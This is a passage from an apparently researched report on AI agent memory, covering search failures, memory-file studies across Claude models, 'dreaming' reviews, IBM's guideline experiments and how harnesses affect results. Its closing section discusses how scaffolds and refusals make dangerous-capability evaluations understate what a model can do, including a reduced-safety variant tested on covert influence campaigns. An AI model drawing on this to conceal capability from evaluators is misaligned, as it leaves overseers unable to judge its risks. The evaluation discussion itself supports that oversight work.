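Keyword search misses passages that use a different word from the agent's query, so an agent that searches the database log for "cost" won't find lines that contain only `prc`. Search by meaning can find different wordings, but it also returns passages that are on the same topic but irrelevant to the question. In Li and colleagues' tests, keyword search scored higher on average than search by meaning or a combination of the two, though the differences were small.

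A more basic failure is that the agent never searches. The undated position paper *memory is not search* argues that a system must already have some memory to know when to search and what for. The file of price conventions described in the section on notes had the same weakness. A short note in the prompt avoids it.

Questions that depend on many scattered facts are also difficult. Suppose a user says she cycles to work whenever she lives near the office, and months later says she has moved next door to it. A search for how she commutes may find the first message and miss the second. Bao and colleagues tested questions like this, where one change affects other facts, and questions that require collecting several facts. The table shows DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy with different amounts of text.

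| What the model reads | Collecting several facts | Following the effects of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 15 passages found by RAW-RAG | 21% | 4% |
| The whole conversation | 59% | 48% |
| Only the relevant evidence | 63% | 82% |

The model could answer most of the questions in the last column when it had the right evidence, so the main problem was finding that evidence. ReFind, which can search repeatedly, also did badly on questions that combined several changed facts. It scored 8.8% with GPT-4o mini, and the 15 other methods in that comparison all scored 7% or less.

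Long records are manageable when agents can write code to filter them, as PRO-LONG's agents did with logs of more than 320,000 lines. The difficulty is keeping the search results short. When Bao and colleagues gave the model 120 passages instead of 15, its score fell by 14.6 points. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) warns that a standard coding agent may search stored records too little, too much or inefficiently. Its design keeps the full records but adds instructions for searching them, an overview of what each contains and a script for common lookups.

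## How the gain depends on the model

An agent benefits from saved records or notes only if it opens them, and some models do this far more reliably than others. Anthropic compared successive versions of Claude in its November 2026 study of agent memory. The study defines memory as what an agent learns from experience and keeps between sessions, which excludes weight changes and summaries made within one task.

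### Successive models on the same database

One experiment uses the database questions from Continual Learning Bench. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, each question starts a new session, and the agent carries over only a folder of memory files. After answering, it receives the correct answer and can write a note for later questions.

To learn from a wrong answer, the agent has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and turn the result into a rule. For example, the agent might report an average headphone price that is a hundred times too high. The next instance can avoid this error if the agent notes that electronics prices are in cents and includes the query that confirmed it, but not if the agent only lists possible causes, such as duplicate rows or a wrong currency.

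Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept scattered files, each with a few untested ideas. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections for the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to write tested rules. Most of its entries gave a rule, the reason for believing it, answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also wrote tested rules.

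*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박, 2026) summarises the study in Korean and gives average scores for the three strongest models. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those scores, taking 1.0 as the maximum.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain | Share of the room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.19 | 53% |
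| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.18 | 53% |

Sonnet 4.6 gained much less in Asawa and colleagues' original experiments. A notepad raised its score on these questions by about 0.09, or 11% of the room for improvement. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's agents keep files instead of a notepad and see the correct answers.

Anthropic's other results suggest why Sonnet 4.6 gained so little. It read its memory files before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so in nine out of ten without a reminder. When Anthropic added a sentence telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the files first and test its guesses, its score almost doubled, nearly matching that of Opus 5.5 with no memory. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives figures of 0.364 and 0.641 for an "older model", which appear to come from this test.

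Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 gained clearly from memory when Anthropic told them only that the folder existed. Anthropic then tried stricter rules, one at a time, and both models lost most of the gain when told to record only failures. This is likely because a correct answer also confirms which table and units the agent used, which saves queries on the next question. Jayaram and colleagues report that in the IBM memory system from the section on measurement, 228 of the 290 lessons DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote came from successful attempts, so a failures-only rule would have excluded most of them.

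### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic also had Claude models play *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which badges mark progress, with a folder they could read and edit. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. It had made a file for every battle, every item and every character it met. Fable 5 had won four badges and kept nine files in two folders, plus a top-level file called `global.md`. (Lorica's count of ten includes that file.)

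Much of what Sonnet 3.7 recorded went out of date as the game progressed, and it spent more and more of its steps maintaining the files. Near step 10,000, it began its fourth set of "main" memory folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

Fable 5 did not record anything the screen already showed, such as its money and position. Its `global.md` held the current goal, plans for coming battles and its own rules for using the memory. It kept routes in one folder and tactics in the other. After failing seven times to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest Pokémon to catch, it changed the rhythm of its button presses and succeeded. It then wrote a rule to change the rhythm after three failures. That rule may be a superstition, because catching a Pokémon is partly a matter of luck and one success after a change is weak evidence that the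 change caused it.

Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes and finished the game. But a newer model may also read the screen better, plan better and know more about the game, and 机器之心 reports no runs with the memory wiped. *Pokémon Red* has been a popular subject for written guides for decades. *The Brave Wanderer*, a blogger's account of similar experiments, reports that in the related game *FireRed*, Fable 5 wrote down the name of an item 141 turns before the game showed it. The number of badges is therefore poor evidence of how much the notes contributed. The note files are better evidence that the models had learned to choose what to keep.

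### Correcting a false note between sessions

Even a model that chooses well what to record can write down something false. Anthropic's remedy is dreaming, a review between sessions. It resembles what Letta and researchers at Berkeley call "sleep-time compute", which uses idle time to prepare information for later questions.

One test case comes from Anthropic's *Pokémon* runs. To reach Cerulean City, the player has to cross a mountain from west to east. A player who steps off a ledge near the western entrance lands back on the earlier road and can't climb up again. Claude used the nearby Pokémon Center as its landmark, but had wrongly noted that it was on the eastern side.

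1. Claude left the building, concluded that the mountain was already behind it, and marked the crossing as done.
2. It walked on and dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop.
3. It decided that it had simply gone too far west, which fitted the false note, and tried again.
4. After the third fall it wrote that it should stop. The test program's automatic reply told it to continue, so it went back to an earlier town for supplies. It never reached Cerulean City.

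Anthropic then ran the dreaming process on the same folder. Claude compared the notes with the logs, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, the agent walked straight back to the mountain and went on to Cerulean City.

The agent had read its own failures as support for the false belief, but the reviewer could find evidence in the logs from before the agent formed that belief. Anthropic knew that this folder contained a serious error, so the repair doesn't show how often dreaming finds errors that nobody suspects. It also doesn't show how often dreaming damages correct notes, as repeated revision did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

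A reviewer also has to know where a note came from. According to *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's product logs which agent and session wrote each memory. This information is easy to lose. An early version of IBM's software rebuilt the details of each merged lesson from a fixed list of fields, and silently dropped any that weren't on it.

### A wiki beside the search tool

Dreaming can also create new documents from the records. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files, or 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Agents running Opus 5 explored the files in up to 128 sessions and wrote a wiki of linked pages on different topics. They merged duplicate pages, checked claims against the files and coordinated through a shared log. The researchers then asked 25 questions about the collection and measured the share of grading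 criteria that the answers met.

| What the agent could use | After 2 sessions | After 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13% | 48% |
| Search and wiki | 54% | 61% |
| Search only | 53% | 53% |

The wiki alone never scored as high as search. Adding the wiki to search gained eight points, but only after many sessions; the first version added one point at most. With 25 questions, a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference.

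The agent also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question with both tools than with search alone. Whether the total saving exceeds the tokens used to build the wiki depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 sessions used 200,000 tokens, for example, the two would be equal after 1,280 questions.

Kumar reported that, in the tests described in the previous section, dreaming added nothing to log search for strong models. Anthropic's tests on legal documents suggest when to expect a gain over search alone. On 24 questions about mergers, more than half of which required facts from several documents, agents met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where searching one document usually turned up the answer, the wiki gave no clear advantage. On a third, the agents turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 68-page wiki of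 203 kilobytes, so the originals would have been shorter to read.

The instructions for building the wiki also mattered. In a simulated company takeover, several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries. A briefing based on this wiki contained 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, each contract had its own page, written by a single agent, with the terms quoted exactly. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, reports a result of 100%, or all 57 facts by Lorica's count. Because Claude revised the instructions after seeing what the first briefing had missed, a new takeover with different contracts would be a fairer test.

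An agent finds a wiki page only if it looks for one, so dreaming can also move the most important notes into text that the scaffold loads at the start of every session. This text has to stay short, because a false line affects every session and models follow long instruction files less reliably. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest.

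### How many lessons a model can use

The IBM study shows most clearly how much text a model can use. In IBM's system, an agent writes one to three short lessons after each practice task. The system then merges equivalent lessons into guidelines and records how many lessons support each one. The same model writes the lessons, merges them and takes the test, without help from a stronger model. Jayaram and colleagues tested the guidelines on 168 AppWorld tasks. The table shows the results when the scaffold put all of a model's guidelines in the prompt.

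| Model | Guidelines | Tasks completed without them | With all of them | Share of the room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 207 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 38% |
| GLM-5 | 72 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 191 | 79.8% | 89.3% | 47% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87 | 63.4% | 64.6% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 199 | 39.9% | 51.2% | 19% |

The weakest model gained the most in percentage points. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 gained the most as a share of the room for improvement, but GPT-5.5's gain is only about five tasks, as large as the noise between runs.

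DeepSeek completed more tasks as the number of guidelines grew, from 82.7% with 12 to 83.9% with 19, 85.7% with 47 and 89.3% with all 191. The 12 were a model's attempt at a short list of the most relevant rules. They read well but produced less than a third of the full set's gain. Three quarters of the guidelines in the full set each came from a single lesson, and a summariser tends to drop such lessons as unimportant.

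The weak model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of the guidelines than with all 199. It completed 51.2% of tasks with the full set, 53.6% with a core of 24, and 55.4% when the scaffold also added a few from practice tasks similar to the current one, for about 29 in all. With the best selection it completed seven more tasks than with the full set. That is slightly more than the noise, and Jayaram and colleagues used the test tasks themselves to pick the best of four settings. The saving in tokens is more certain. The selection used 116,000 per task, compared with 166,000 for the full set and 110,000 for no guidelines.

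A model's score without memory doesn't predict the gain. GLM-5 started at 87.5% and gained nothing. But GLM-5.3-Flash, running in an IBM product called CUGA, started at 87.8% and reached 93.2% with its 164 guidelines, averaged over two runs. With a selection of 29, it reached only 88.4%. The models had different scaffolds and wrote different guidelines, and either difference could explain the contrast.

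The gains were often largest on tasks that a model could almost do. On tasks of medium difficulty, DeepSeek improved from 81.2% to 97.9%. Jayaram and colleagues describe the hard tasks as a ceiling for gpt-oss-120b because it still rarely completed every version of one, though it improved from 19.1% to 31.8% on single hard tasks.

A guideline can be wrong even when many lessons support it. DeepSeek had concluded from several attempts that it should keep requesting pages of results until one had fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed that the limit was 20, but the app's default was 5, so it took the first page of five items for the last and missed the rest. Jayaram and colleagues corrected the guideline by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page was empty. IBM's system can't detect false or outdated guidelines, and the researchers say they wouldn't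 leave such a memory running unattended without that ability.

### Training a model to use its notes

In the IBM study, each model both wrote and read its own guidelines, so a weak result could come from poor notes or from poor use of them. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the notes fixed and trained the model that read them. Engram works on memory for AI agents and has a commercial interest in the result.

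Another agent, built on Claude models, wrote the notes in advance. A note might, for example, identify the current set-up guide for new engineers and list the steps of the old guide that no longer apply. Engram then trained two smaller models, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3-Flash, to answer questions using both the notes and the original files. Before training, each model had the notes and a prompt optimised with GEPA. Engram used GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described in the section on prompt optimisation, rewarding correct answers and penalising cost.

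Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points on three collections: the files of an invented law firm, the data of an invented office-supplies business and Engram's own workspace. Engram reports that the trained models also did better than leading models that had the same notes. Training cost 5% to 30% as much as building the notes.

The practice questions were different from the test questions but came from the same collections, so the models may also have become familiar with the original files. One result suggests that they learned something more general about using notes. After agents had made 23 million tokens of edits, a model trained on the first version of the notes still did better than an untrained one.

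### Whether better models need less

McAteer (2026) argues in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* that training keeps building parts of the harness into models' weights, and that engineers then delete the parts they no longer need. For example, the ReAct loop began only as a way of prompting, but developers now train models to work in it. McAteer expects that what remains of the harness will mostly help people direct their attention.

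Better models may also get more from the same scaffold. McAteer's own history of agents supports this view, since he writes that a loop "amplifies the capability a model has". An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. This is how McAteer explains the 2023 failure of AutoGPT, which gave weak models long tasks to carry out alone.

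Both effects can occur at once, as a simple formula shows:

```
gain = (1 − s) × u
```

*s* is the model's score without memory and *u* is its normalised gain, with 1.0 as the maximum score. A better model has a higher *s*, which leaves less to gain, but it may also have a higher *u* because it writes and uses notes better. On the database questions, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had an *s* of 0.18 and a *u* of 0.11, for a gain of 0.09. Opus 5 had an *s* of 0.56 and a *u* of about 0.60, for a gain of 0.26. Opus 5's better use of memory far outweighed its smaller room for improvement.

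Opus 5.5 gained 0.18 from memory, less than Opus 5, because its score without memory was 0.09 higher while its score with memory was almost the same. That looks like absorption, though both models may also have been near a practical limit. If Anthropic kept the benchmark's scoring, an agent that knows the whole database but runs one exploratory query per question scores 0.93. If that is the maximum, Opus 5 achieved about 70% of the possible gain and Opus 5.5 about 66%, so the two used their memory about equally well.

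When each model writes its own notes, a better model may gain more only because it writes better notes. Tests that give different models the same notes are more informative. In Continual-ARC, when the small Qwen3.5-9B had to find and open GLM-5.3 Flash's notes itself, it saved less than half as much as GLM did with those notes. Engram's gains also came from changing the model that read the notes while the notes stayed the same. Both results suggest that more capable models get more from the same notes.

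Most of the evidence for absorption concerns instructions on how to work. The reminder to read the memory files helped Sonnet 4.6 a lot, but Sonnet 5 usually read them without it. The rule to record only failures made Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 worse. In METR's comparison, Claude Code and Codex did no better than generic scaffolds. This also fits the pattern, since the models seemed to need little help from their makers' products.

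Training can teach a model to check a column's units, but it can't teach the model that a particular database will move its prices to a new column. So the advice in a scaffold should become less useful as models improve, while facts about a user's own files and tools stay useful until someone trains a model on them or the model can find them just as easily by searching.

The rest of the harness also still matters. McAteer cites Harness-Bench, which ran one model on the same 106 tasks in different harnesses and found scores from 52.4 to 76.2. Someone would have to repeat the comparison with older and newer models to show that such differences are shrinking.

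### What a capability test can miss

Companies and outside evaluators test new models to find out what they can do, including whether they could help with dangerous work. A poor scaffold can make a model look less capable than it is. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.364 on the database with Anthropic's first prompt and 0.641 with one more sentence in the prompt. A test that starts with an empty memory can also understate what a model achieves after weeks on the same job. For Opus 5, the two scores were 0.56 and 0.82.

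Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to put such improvements on a common scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published methods, including tool use, prompting and scaffolding, and estimated how much more computing power in training would have raised the score by the same amount. The estimate was more than fivefold for most methods and more than twentyfold for some. These estimates rely on earlier papers about models that are now old, and a method that helps on one benchmark may do nothing on another. They are therefore stronger evidence that the effect can be large than of how large it is in 2026.

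Evaluators can check whether a different scaffold changes the result, as METR did with Claude Code and Codex, but they often have limited time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget. METR called the evaluation preliminary. Ten days leave little time to develop a scaffold for a new model, or for an agent to build up a useful memory.

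Refusals can also hide ability, because a model gets no credit for a task it declines, even if it could do it. To test whether Opus 5.5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training (Opus 5.5 *System Card*, 2026). This version proved more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1.

Users can keep improving prompts, tools and notes for years after a release, and if the weights are public, they can also train the model to use them. Evaluators can't test these later scaffolds in advance, so a score from before the release measures the model together with the best scaffold they had at the time.
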